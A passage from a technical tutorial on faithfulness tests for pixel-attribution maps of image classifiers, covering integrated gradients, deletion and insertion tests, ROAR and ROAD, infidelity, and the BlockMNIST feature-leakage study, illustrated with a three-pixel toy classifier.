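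For 1 − exp(−5x), the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993, so the method recovers the whole change. For the three-pixel classifier's full stroke (1, 1, 0) and a blank baseline, the images on the path are (α, α, 0) for α from 0 to 1. Each stroke pixel's weight is 4 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average is 2. The gap pixel's weight is −3 throughout, but its value stays at 0, so it contributes nothing. The contributions are (2, 2, 0), which add up to the score of 4. Gradient times input gave (0, 0, 0) for this image.

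Integrated gradients corrects the total, but the average weights still aren't a reliable linear approximation. We can see this by running the test from the full stroke with both sets of weights.

| Edit to the full stroke | Actual change in score | Predicted by the weights at the image (0, 0, −3) | Predicted by the average weights (2, 2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a alone | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Fade both stroke pixels to half | 0 | 0 | −2 |
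| Erase both stroke pixels | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Fill the gap | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The average weights correctly predict the effect of returning to the baseline, by construction, but give wrong predictions for edits that stop partway. The ordinary weights are accurate for the small edits but not for the large one. The choice of weights therefore depends on which edits are being analyzed.

#### The baseline and the path

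As with gradient times input, changing the baseline changes the contributions. If the baseline is a page of solid ink, the contributions for the full stroke become (0, 0, 3). Sarpong and Commey cite work in which an all-zero baseline and an average-image baseline gave opposite signs for most inputs. A variant called expected gradients averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. This avoids relying on one arbitrary image, but the contributions then measure how this digit differs from a typical one.

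The path can also change how the total is divided between pixels, although the total is the same for every path between the same two images. If we ink pixel a fully before starting on b, a gets 4 and b gets nothing. If we reverse the order, b gets all 4. The straight line treats the two pixels alike, which is a good reason to prefer it here, but nothing in the classifier itself makes any of these divisions more correct than the others.

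#### Cancellation

Integrated gradients can give a pixel no contribution even when the score depends on it, because positive and negative slopes can cancel in the average. Suppose the score depends on one pixel as 4x(1 − x), where x is 0 for blank and 1 for full ink. The slope falls from 4 at blank to −4 at full ink and averages 0, so integrated gradients assigns the pixel 0, although changing it from either extreme to mid-grey would raise the score by 1. Raskutti and colleagues warn about this kind of cancellation in several methods that average over many effects. So neither a zero from integrated gradients nor a zero weight proves that the classifier ignores a pixel. In this example, the ordinary weight at full ink is −4, which would reveal the dependence.

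#### Images that are not digits

The path can pass through images unlike any in the training data, where training didn't constrain the slopes. With a black baseline, the path to an MNIST digit consists of faded copies of that digit. People can still read most of these, so the problem is milder than with another digit as the baseline, where the path would show two digits laid over each other. But MNIST strokes are normally bright, so a very faint digit is still unusual. In the three-pixel example, all the credit for the stroke comes from the fainter half of the path. If real digit classifiers saturate in the same way, integrated gradients would mostly describe how they respond to digits much fainter than the one being explained.

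Sarpong and Commey describe one alternative that starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. This avoids the black baseline, but the resulting numbers no longer divide the score among the original pixels.

### Five methods on ten zeros

Raskutti and colleagues compared integrated gradients with four other methods on MNIST. They used a small pretrained convolutional network and ten images of a 0, the five that the network classified with the highest probability and the five with the lowest. Two of the methods, SHAP and MinSHAP, use Shapley values from game theory. Both reveal the pixels in many orders and record how much the output changes when each pixel appears. SHAP averages each pixel's changes, while MinSHAP takes the smallest.

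| Method | What the maps looked like |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | Close to zero for confidently classified digits |
| Gradient times input | Clearer than the gradient when the gradient was not zero, but also empty for confident digits |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | Strong patterns even for confident digits |
| SHAP | Diffuse |
| MinSHAP | Clearer patterns around the digit |

The experiment confirms that saturation is a practical problem on MNIST and that averaging along a path can avoid it. It is weaker evidence that integrated gradients produces faithful maps, because the comparison was made by eye on ten images of a single digit. Like gradient times input, integrated gradients also multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so the digit's outline appears almost automatically. Raskutti and colleagues attribute some of the clarity of gradient times input to this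 multiplication.

Raskutti and colleagues also trace the empty gradient maps to saturation at the network's final layer. If they are right, explaining the log-odds might have filled in these maps without a path or baseline, but they did not try this. The SHAP maps may be diffuse partly because they used too few pixel combinations. They used 7,300, fewer than ten for each of the 784 pixels, and say that more might have made the patterns clearer, though each Shapley method already took about an hour.

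### How much one weight map reveals

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much someone who has only the score and weight map for one image, and cannot run the classifier on anything else, learns about its behavior on other images.

They start from a set of functions that the classifier might be. Knowing the score at one image rules out every function that gives a different score there, and knowing the weights rules out some more. They call the explanation informative if the functions left after the second step are less flexible as a group than those left after the first. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best function in a group can match random labels of +1 and −1 on a random set of points.

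| What we know about the function beforehand | Are the weights at one image informative? |
|---|---|
| It is linear, with bounded weights | Yes, they determine it completely |
| It is smooth and never more than a tiny amount ε from a linear function | No |
| It is any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1 | No |
| It is a polynomial of any degree with values between −1 and 1 | No |
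| It is a polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients | Yes |
| Its slopes are bounded, and so is the rate at which they change | Yes |

The proofs of the negative results use the same idea. They start with any function that fits the random labels well and change it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the image, so that its slope there has whatever value the explanation requires. The neighbourhood can be small enough to exclude all the other points, so the function fits them as well as before. Knowing the slope at the image therefore doesn't narrow down the function's values at those points.

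A function can follow a straight line almost perfectly and still have any slope at a single point, because ripples too small to see on a graph can be steep. A speckled weight map could therefore arise even if the classifier behaves quite simply at the scale of a pen stroke. Ruling this out requires a limit on how fast the slopes change, as well as on how large they are.

These results do not show that weights are wrong, or uninformative about every trained network. A digit classifier isn't an arbitrary differentiable function, and nobody has shown how close trained networks come to the worst case. Günther and colleagues are mainly concerned with people such as loan applicants, who have to take an explanation on trust, whereas someone who has the classifier can run it on as many edited images as they like. However, "informative" is an easy requirement to meet, since any reduction in flexibility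 counts.

Günther and colleagues also show how to repair an uninformative explanation. Along with the weights, the provider states a radius r and a number δ, and guarantees that for any two images within r of the original, the weights differ by at most δ times the distance between the images. This guarantee makes the weights informative about any differentiable function with bounded slopes. It also limits the error of the linear approximation to δ·D²/2 for an edit of length D, where D is no larger than r.

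This guarantee works poorly for ReLU networks because their weights jump at the boundary of a region. No finite δ can cover a jump, so the radius would typically be limited to about 0.0006 for the ordinary network that Lee and colleagues measured. A looser guarantee suits these networks better. If the difference between the weights at the original image and those anywhere within r of it has length at most η, then an edit of length D within that radius produces an error of at most η·D. To keep the error below 0.5 when erasing 20 fully inked pixels, η would have to be about 0.11 or less.

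Finding the true value of η means searching every region within reach, which is impractical for a large network. Lee and colleagues had to rely on samples when they studied photographs, and sampling can miss the worst case. The test on chosen edits has the same limitation. Small errors on 500 erased strokes would be good evidence about erasing strokes from similar digits, but they would not guarantee small errors on edits that the tester did not try.

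## Testing the weights by changing pixels

To test the linear approximation, someone has to choose the edits. Deletion and insertion tests instead use the map's pixel ranking to determine the edits. If that ranking is correct, removing the top-ranked pixels should lower the score faster than removing the same number at random.

### Deletion and insertion

The most widely used versions come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). A deletion test of one image goes as follows:

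1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixel with a neutral value, such as black, and record the probability of the class that the map explains.
3. Replace the next pixel as well, record the probability again, and continue until no original pixels are left.
4. Average the recorded probabilities.
5. Repeat the test with the pixels in random order, and again in an order that ignores the classifier, such as from brightest to darkest.

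With N pixels and a probability of P_k after k replacements, the average is

area = (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_N) / N

which is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels replaced. A good map makes the probability drop early, so its area is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. The drop can come very early: *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) mentions a photograph whose label changed after the loss of about 4% of its pixels.

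*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the order of the pixels affects the result. Neither test can therefore check whether a pixel with a weight of 2 matters twice as much as one with a weight of 1.

The three-pixel classifier is small enough that we can try every order of replacing its pixels. We start with the full stroke (1, 1, 0) and replace pixels with black. The table shows the score for 3 instead of a probability.

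| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| a, c, b | 4, 4, 0 | 2.67 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| c, a, b | 4, 4, 0 | 2.67 | 0, 4, 4 | 2.67 |
| Average over all six orders | | 2.22 | | 3.56 |

The weights at this image are (0, 0, −3). If we rank them by absolute value, c comes first and the map does worse than random order on both tests. If we rank them from most positive to most negative, c comes last and the same map gets the best possible result on both. Anyone who reports a deletion area therefore has to say how they handled the signs.

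### Redundant pixels

In the full stroke, either of the two pixels is enough to keep the score's 4 points. The score loses those points only when both pixels are deleted, so even the best deletion curve starts flat.

The order a, c, b ties for best on the insertion test but ties for worst on the deletion test. An order scores well on insertion if it puts a pixel that is enough by itself early, and on deletion if it puts every copy of the evidence early. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) separates sensitivity from sufficiency because a small change to a pixel can change the output a lot even when the image holds the same information elsewhere.

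*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines two similar measures from text classification. Sufficiency is the drop in score after keeping only the marked parts, and comprehensiveness is the drop after removing them. A map that marks only pixel a has perfect sufficiency, because pixel a alone still scores 4. Its comprehensiveness is zero, the same as for a map that marks nothing. Shanklin and colleagues show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice of measure has to depend on the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness matters more when the purpose is to find everything a digit classifier could fall back on.

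According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours more spread-out ones. The paper recommends deletion because the altered images stay close to the original, but they do so only in the early steps.

### Ink and blank pixels

Deletion to black has a serious weakness on MNIST because most pixels are already black, so replacing them does nothing, whatever their weights. The gap in the three-pixel image has a weight of −3, and filling it with ink would lower the score from 4 to 1, but deletion to black leaves it black. The test therefore can't measure negative evidence in the background, such as the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. It also penalises plain weight maps, because deleting a blank pixel with a large weight uses up an early step without changing the score.

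Ranking pixels by ink alone avoids that penalty without using the classifier. In the three-pixel example, this gives the order a, b, c, the best possible on both tests. Contribution maps with a blank baseline get much of the same advantage because only inked pixels can have non-zero contributions.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives results for 100 MNIST images, with pixels replaced by black. The methods tested include RISE and ε-LRP. RISE, from the paper of the same name, repeatedly hides random parts of the image and credits the parts that were visible when the score was high. ε-LRP passes the score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer.

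| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.120 |
| ε-LRP | 0.976 | 0.120 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.973 | 0.126 |
| LIME | 0.807 | 0.388 |

The first three are practically tied, probably because most of each score comes from blank images. An average MNIST digit has ink in about 150 of its 784 pixels, so a ranking that puts all the ink first leaves a blank image after a fifth of the steps. The remaining four fifths measure only how the classifier responds to a blank image. The classifier's ten probabilities for that image add up to 1, so the right class gets 0.1 on average if the test uses equal numbers of each digit. (Accuracy is also 0.1, because a blank image always gets the same label.) Blank images then contribute about 0.08 to the area, or two thirds of the best deletion result in the table. Without the result for ranking pixels by ink alone, we can't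 tell how much of the rest reflects information about the classifier.

#### Replacing with grey or ink

Pixels can be replaced with a value other than black, sometimes by accident. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) coded MNIST from −1 for background to 1 for ink and replaced pixels with 0. Zero is mid-grey in this coding, so each replacement either faded some ink or added some to the background.

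Ancona and colleagues compared two maps of a 0. Integrated gradients marked the blank centre of the digit, but Occlusion-1, which replaces one pixel at a time and records the change in score, did not. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Occlusion-1 affected the score more at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking affected it more. The researchers suggest that the blank central pixels matter little individually but a lot together. Replacing pixels with black could not have revealed this, because the blank pixels are already black.

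A fairer version of deletion for pixel weights would change each pixel in the direction that should lower the score, erasing ink where the weight is positive and adding it where the weight is negative. If a pixel has weight w and value x between 0 and 1, the predicted drop is w·x for erasing ink and −w·(1 − x) for adding it, and we can rank pixels by the larger drop. At the full stroke, this ranks the gap first, and the score drops by 3, as predicted. But isolated white dots on a black background look nothing like handwriting, so it would be better to add ink in patches about as wide as a pen stroke.

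### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a test in which ink alone is a poor guide. They trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy and tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, purely by erasing. For each pixel they computed

difference = contribution to the original class − contribution to the target class

They erased pixels with positive differences, largest first, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They then measured how far this moved the log-odds between the two classes towards the target, for 1,000 test images of the original digit.

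Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, did best. It compares each unit's output for the image with its output for a baseline and passes the differences back through the network. The best-performing version treats positive and negative changes separately. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so they concluded that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. The nearly empty gradient maps that Raskutti and colleagues got for confident 0s are consistent with this, because they came from saturation at the final layer and this test used contributions to class scores.

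*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and repeated the test to support it. Methods closer to exact Shapley values changed the log-odds more, but the test used only 20 images.

The three-pixel classifier passes this test. With ink in all three pixels, the image scores 1 for the digit 3 and 5 for the digit 8, so the classifier labels it an 8. The difference between the two scores depends only on c. Erasing c changes the scores to 4 and 2, and the label changes to 3.

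An ink ranking doesn't show which side of an 8 to erase, so beating it shows little here. A stronger control is the average 8 minus the average 3, which identifies the left side of the 8 without using a classifier. The test also works in only one direction, because erasing pixels can't turn a 3 into an 8. And an average digit has about 157 pixels of ink, so a 157-pixel limit still lets a method erase nearly all of it.

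### Random sets of pixels

Deletion follows a single path from the original image to a blank one. Ancona and colleagues wanted to know whether contributions predict the effect of removing any set of pixels. They say that a map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n pixels,

sum of the set's contributions = f(x) − f(x with the set replaced by zero)

The three-pixel classifier shows why a map can't satisfy this for every n. Erasing a or b alone has no effect, so each pixel's contribution would have to be 0. But erasing both removes 4 points, so the two contributions would also have to add up to 4. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied satisfy the condition for all n only if the model is linear on the task.

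They therefore measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. For each value of n, from 1 to about 80% of the pixels, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels per image and averaged the correlation over about a thousand images. On MNIST, they tested a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four types of unit. Occlusion-1 had a perfect correlation at n = 1, by design, but its correlation fell as n increased. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large sets. In the fully connected network with tanh units, which level off smoothly in both directions, gradient times input behaved more like Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods did.

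A high correlation can hide large errors. Integrated gradients gives the full stroke contributions of (2, 2, 0).

| Pixels erased | Predicted drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 4 |
| a and c | 2 | 0 |
| b and c | 2 | 0 |

The correlation is exactly 1, although two of the three predictions are wrong by 2 points.

Random sets also tend to be scattered pixels, and neighbouring pixels can carry similar information. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that the correlations for photographs were all in the lowest tenth of the scale, which made the methods hard to tell apart. Removing square tiles instead of single pixels raised the correlations to about 30% of the scale. A clear ranking could still be wrong. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested sensitivity-n on networks built so that the correct maps are known, and found that it agreed much less with the correct ranking in one setting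 than in another.

### Infidelity

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposed infidelity, the average squared difference between predicted and actual changes. Unlike a correlation, it penalises predictions of the wrong size. For the three edits in the table above, the average weights from integrated gradients have an infidelity of (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The ordinary weights predict no drop and have an infidelity of 16/3 = 5.33.

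Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of edit.

| Edit | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one pixel | Gradient |
| Setting one pixel to zero | Occlusion-1 |
| Moving the whole image to the baseline | Any map whose contributions add up to the full change, such as integrated gradients |
| Removing random sets of pixels, with each size of set weighted as in Shapley values | SHAP |

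Apart from the gradient, the method's values are the optimal weights multiplied by the change in each pixel, so the choice of edits largely determines which method scores best.

For MNIST, they moved each image to a baseline with random noise added, which changes blank pixels as well as inked ones. They also computed the map that minimises infidelity for these edits.

| Map | Infidelity on MNIST |
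|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.52 |
| Map optimised for these edits | 0.51 |

The optimised map was bound to have lower infidelity than the gradient, but its low value suggests that most of the gradient's 4.12 comes from having the wrong slopes for changes this large. A map of all zeros would make the comparison easier to interpret, because its infidelity is the average squared change in the classifier's score. If that were about 5, the gradient would be predicting almost none of the change.

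In a second experiment, the edits removed whole squares of pixels, because Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels loses very little information. The optimised map scored 0.46, SHAP 1.20 and gradient times input 2.38. SmoothGrad improved the gradient in both experiments, but tiny edits would favour the plain gradient.

### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that they run the classifier on images unlike any it was trained on. A drop in the score could mean that the edit removed evidence the classifier used, or only that the classifier responds badly to unfamiliar images.

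In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the altered images being unlike the ones it was trained on.

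The effect can make a terrible map look good. Hooker and colleagues used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked those four last. Accuracy still fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked inputs without retraining the model. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs.

#### Retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use the map to replace the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, then train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy. They did this at several levels of removal, with five networks at each. On three collections of photographs, rankings by the gradient, by integrated gradients and by guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative slopes) were no better than a random order or an edge filter that doesn't use the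 network. Plain SmoothGrad was no better than random either, but averaging the squares of the noisy gradients worked far better.

Retraining takes a lot of compute for photographs but little for MNIST. Training five networks at each of five levels means 25 networks per map, which the code in *Omniscaling to MNIST* could train in seconds.

The obvious reply is that the retrained network is a different model. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but it fails for evidence that the original network ignored. If accuracy doesn't drop, the original network may still have relied on the removed pixels, because the new one can switch to redundant neighbours. ROAR therefore measures something close to risk-based relevance, whereas a pixel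 weight describes functional relevance in one particular network. It is a better test of whether a ranking finds information about the digit than of whether it describes the classifier. (DiffROAR, a variant, compares networks retrained on only the highest-ranked pixels with networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked.)

#### Realistic filling-in

Retraining creates a new problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify small photographs using only the positions of the removed pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

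This could be even worse on MNIST. Suppose we rank pixels by ink and remove every inked pixel of a 3. Replacing them with the average pixel value leaves a dark grey 3 on a black background, which a retrained network should read easily, so the ranking looks useless. The same ranking looks perfect if we replace them with black, because the image is then blank.

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to spot. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonals. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

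The study tested eight attribution methods by removing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. A good method should do well in both. The table gives the rank correlation between the results of different versions of the test.

| Comparison | Fixed replacement | ROAD's filling-in |
|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
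| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now makes little difference to the ranking, they recommend skipping it, which cuts the running time by about 99% and avoids the objection that the retrained network is a different model. The tests are now much more consistent, but they can still share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps, probably because following a blurry map removes solid patches, which the surrounding pixels can't replace. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects.

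ROAD also doesn't solve the problem of negative evidence on MNIST. It fills in a blank pixel surrounded by blank pixels as blank, apart from the noise, so the gaps in a 3 stay empty.

Removing pixels can produce strange images, so a ranking can also do well by finding pixels whose removal confuses the network, even if the network doesn't normally rely on them. This is a particular risk for maps optimised for the test. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas. During training, they remove whole regions on grids of varying size, partly to prevent such shortcuts. Because the maps are optimised for deletion and insertion, good results on those tests are weak evidence that the maps are faithful.

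### How settings changed the results for breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much these choices can matter. The researchers used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The network classified about 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. The researchers ran deletion tests with four ways of handling the removed patches: filling them with black, filling them with white, filling them with the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking, which made the network skip them. The black and white values were outside the range of the real scans.

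| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods combine gradients with the network's internal features or attention. With black replacement, the best method beat random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best margin over random order was 0.176. Someone who tested only with black replacement would have concluded that the maps were nearly worthless.

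The choice of class had a large effect too. The researchers averaged the maps over all three classes so that they no longer referred to just one. Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336, tied for the best, to 0.475, the worst of the eight methods in that comparison. Averaging over classes may not explain the whole change, because the averaged maps also used the sizes of the gradients without their signs.

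Other differences were too small to mean much. Gradient Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM over the first 30% of the deletion curve (0.110 to 0.117, where lower is better), but Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 to 0.621). The study presents such reversals as evidence that rankings depend on the protocol, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the two methods may be equally good.

The study names patch size as another choice that can affect the result but gives no numbers for it. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, maps made by covering parts of a photograph with grey squares highlighted the main subject only when the squares were large.

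### Settings to fix in advance

With this many choices, a tester could easily try several and report the one that favours a preferred map. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. The following settings would be reasonable for a test of pixel weights on 3s and 8s, provided the tester writes them down before seeing any results.

| Setting | Reasonable choice for 3s and 8s |
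|---|---|
| Output | The score for 3 minus the score for 8 |
| Ranking | Predicted drop in the output, keeping the signs of the weights |
| Replacement | Black for inked pixels and ink for blank ones, with separate results for each |
| Size of edit | Single pixels and patches about as wide as a stroke |
| Part of the curve | The first 20%, since an average digit has no ink left after that, as well as the whole curve |
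| Controls | Random order with patches of the same size, ink alone, and the average 3 minus the average 8 |
| Check for strange images | The same test with ROAD's filling-in for erased ink, or with retraining |
| Images | Several hundred test digits of each class, chosen without looking at their maps |
| Passing mark | A minimum margin over the best control, with a confidence interval |

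## Testing the method where the right answer is known

When a map does badly on a deletion or retraining test, the fault could lie with the map, the classifier or the test, because nobody knows which pixels the classifier uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the images or the classifier so that they know the answer in advance. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ran a retraining test on ordinary images, got a puzzling result, and built a variant of MNIST to explain it. They wanted to check whether pixels with larger absolute weights matter more to the prediction, which is the assumption behind most gradient maps.

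### DiffROAR

ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains, so it never checks whether the bottom-ranked pixels would have been just as useful. DiffROAR compares the two ends of the ranking:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels kept − accuracy with only the bottom k% kept

Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each image separately, kept k% of them, and set the rest to zero in all training and test images. They then trained new networks of the same type on these images, averaging five runs for each value of k from 5% to 100%. A random ranking scores zero on average. A score below zero means the pixels with the largest weights were less useful than those with the smallest.

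| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Above zero | Above zero, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected | Mostly no better than random | Above zero |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Below zero when k is under 40% | Above zero |
| ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Below zero when k is under 40% | Above zero |

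Stronger attacks during training raised the scores further on all four datasets.

Not every network scores below zero. At k = 20%, Shah and colleagues report about −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG-11, while adversarial training brought all three to roughly 15. It seems safer to conclude that ordinary weights rank pixels about as well as chance. Ignoring the signs also accounts for some of the poor results, since an ordinary ResNet-18 did better on CIFAR-10 when the ranking kept them.

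DiffROAR has the same main weakness as ROAR, because the retrained network may use information that the original ignored. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the test is useless if every pixel carries the same information. Without retraining, the ResNets showed the same pattern as before, but ordinary fully connected networks now scored above zero, as the adversarially trained ones did.

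The positions of the kept pixels can also reveal the label, as Rong and colleagues found with ROAR. Shah and colleagues argue that the filler doesn't matter because every image gets the same treatment. They also got the same results on CIFAR-10 with random noise instead of zeros. But changing the filler doesn't hide which pixels were filled, so their positions could still have affected the scores.

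### BlockMNIST

BlockMNIST avoids these problems because its designers know where the evidence is. Each image consists of two 28 by 28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains an MNIST digit, a 0 or a 1, which determines the label. The other, called the null block, always contains the same square with two diagonals. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks and ResNet-18s on these images, and both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the whole null block changed almost no predictions. Yet the weight maps of the ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. The results were the same for 2s and 4s, for 3s and 7s, and for all ten digits.

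The researchers then put the digit in the top block of every image. In this version, BlockMNIST-Top, the ordinary networks' maps marked the digit and left the null block nearly blank. The null block still contained the square, so the square's lines alone can't explain why the original maps marked it. The difference was that the bottom block now never contained a digit.

Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top were about 55% accurate when the digit moved to the bottom, barely better than guessing. Even the convolutional networks had learned to detect digits in a particular place. A network trained on the original BlockMNIST therefore has to learn to detect digits in both places, and the parts that detect a digit at the top may still respond to small changes there when the digit is at the bottom.

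Shah and colleagues also considered whether poor weight maps were remnants of the random initial weights. On their four ordinary datasets, the trained weights were at least ten times as large as the initial ones and uncorrelated with them, so this explanation is unlikely there. It may be more plausible for MNIST, which has many more pixels that are always blank.

### Feature leakage in ten coordinates

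On BlockMNIST, the weights at one image also marked places where the evidence appears in other images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, and they proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task. The smallest case replaces the pixels with ten numbers, x_1 to x_10. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and the other nine are 0. The label is the sign of the nonzero number.

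The theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. Earlier work implies that if training such a network converges, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier, which makes its least confident correct answer as confident as possible for parameters of a fixed overall size. According to the theorem, at least one maximum-margin classifier has weights of the same size on every coordinate that can carry the signal and zero weights on the rest.

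In the ten-coordinate case, the classifier in the proof needs only two different units. Leaving out a constant factor, its score is

s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5

S = max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s)

and a positive score means the label +1. Suppose x_3 is 1 and the rest are 0. Then s = 1 and S = 2. The classifier depends on the five coordinates only through their sum, so it can't respond differently to x_3 and x_5. Lowering either one by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2. (Raising either one by 0.1 adds only 0.1, because this input lies exactly where the second unit switches off.)

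A different network could give the same answers without any leakage. This one checks each coordinate separately:

S′ = sum over i = 1 to 5 of [max(0, 3·x_i − 1) − max(0, −3·x_i − 1)]

When x_3 is 1, only the unit for x_3 is on, so x_3 has a weight of 3 and every other coordinate has a weight of 0. The two networks give the same score, 2 or −2, on all ten inputs that can occur.

| Change to the input with x_3 = 1 | Score of the summing network | Score of the separate-units network |
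|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Erase x_3 | 0 | 0 |
| Change x_5 from 0 to −0.3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Change x_5 from 0 to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change x_8 from 0 to −1 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary training favors the summing network because it needs only one unit to cover all five positions. With parameters of the same overall size, its scores are about 6.5 times as high as those of the separate-units network. But an attacker can bring the sum to 0 by changing every coordinate by 0.2, while an attack on the separate-units network needs a limit of 0.4 to succeed.

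Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to the separate-units network. They state this for limits close to 0.5, where that network would fail, so the conjecture needs some correction. When they trained networks with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary training gave all five possible signal coordinates equal weight, as the theorem predicts, and adversarial training with a limit of 0.35 left weight only on the coordinate that carried the signal.

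The theorem shows only that one maximum-margin classifier leaks, not that all do, and it assumes infinite width. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied finite networks, following gradient descent step by step. Their data formed k clusters divided into two classes. Each hidden unit came to represent an average of several cluster centres, and the network could withstand input changes only about 1/√k as large as the best network could. When they gave each cluster its own label, the network learned the clusters separately and became robust.

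Their proof doesn't cover weight maps, and it requires the cluster centres to be at right angles, whereas +1 and −1 at the same coordinate point in opposite directions. Still, it suggests a simple experiment on BlockMNIST. We could train with four labels (0 at the top, 0 at the bottom, 1 at the top and 1 at the bottom) and see whether the null block fades from the map.

### Are the leaked weights wrong?

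In the ten-coordinate example, the weights are correct. The summing network's score falls when x_5 falls, at the same rate as when x_3 falls. Erasing x_5 has no effect, but only because x_5 is already 0. The weights show which changes to this input would change the score, while erasure shows which parts of the input produced it.

The two questions have different answers on BlockMNIST too. Adding ink to the null block could start to form a digit, just as adding ink to the gaps of a 3 could start to form an 8. Shah and colleagues accept that the weights reflect hypothetical changes of this kind, and call this "intuitive" in hindsight. They object that people use attribution maps to find the parts of an image that led to the prediction, and would conclude from these maps that the square mattered.

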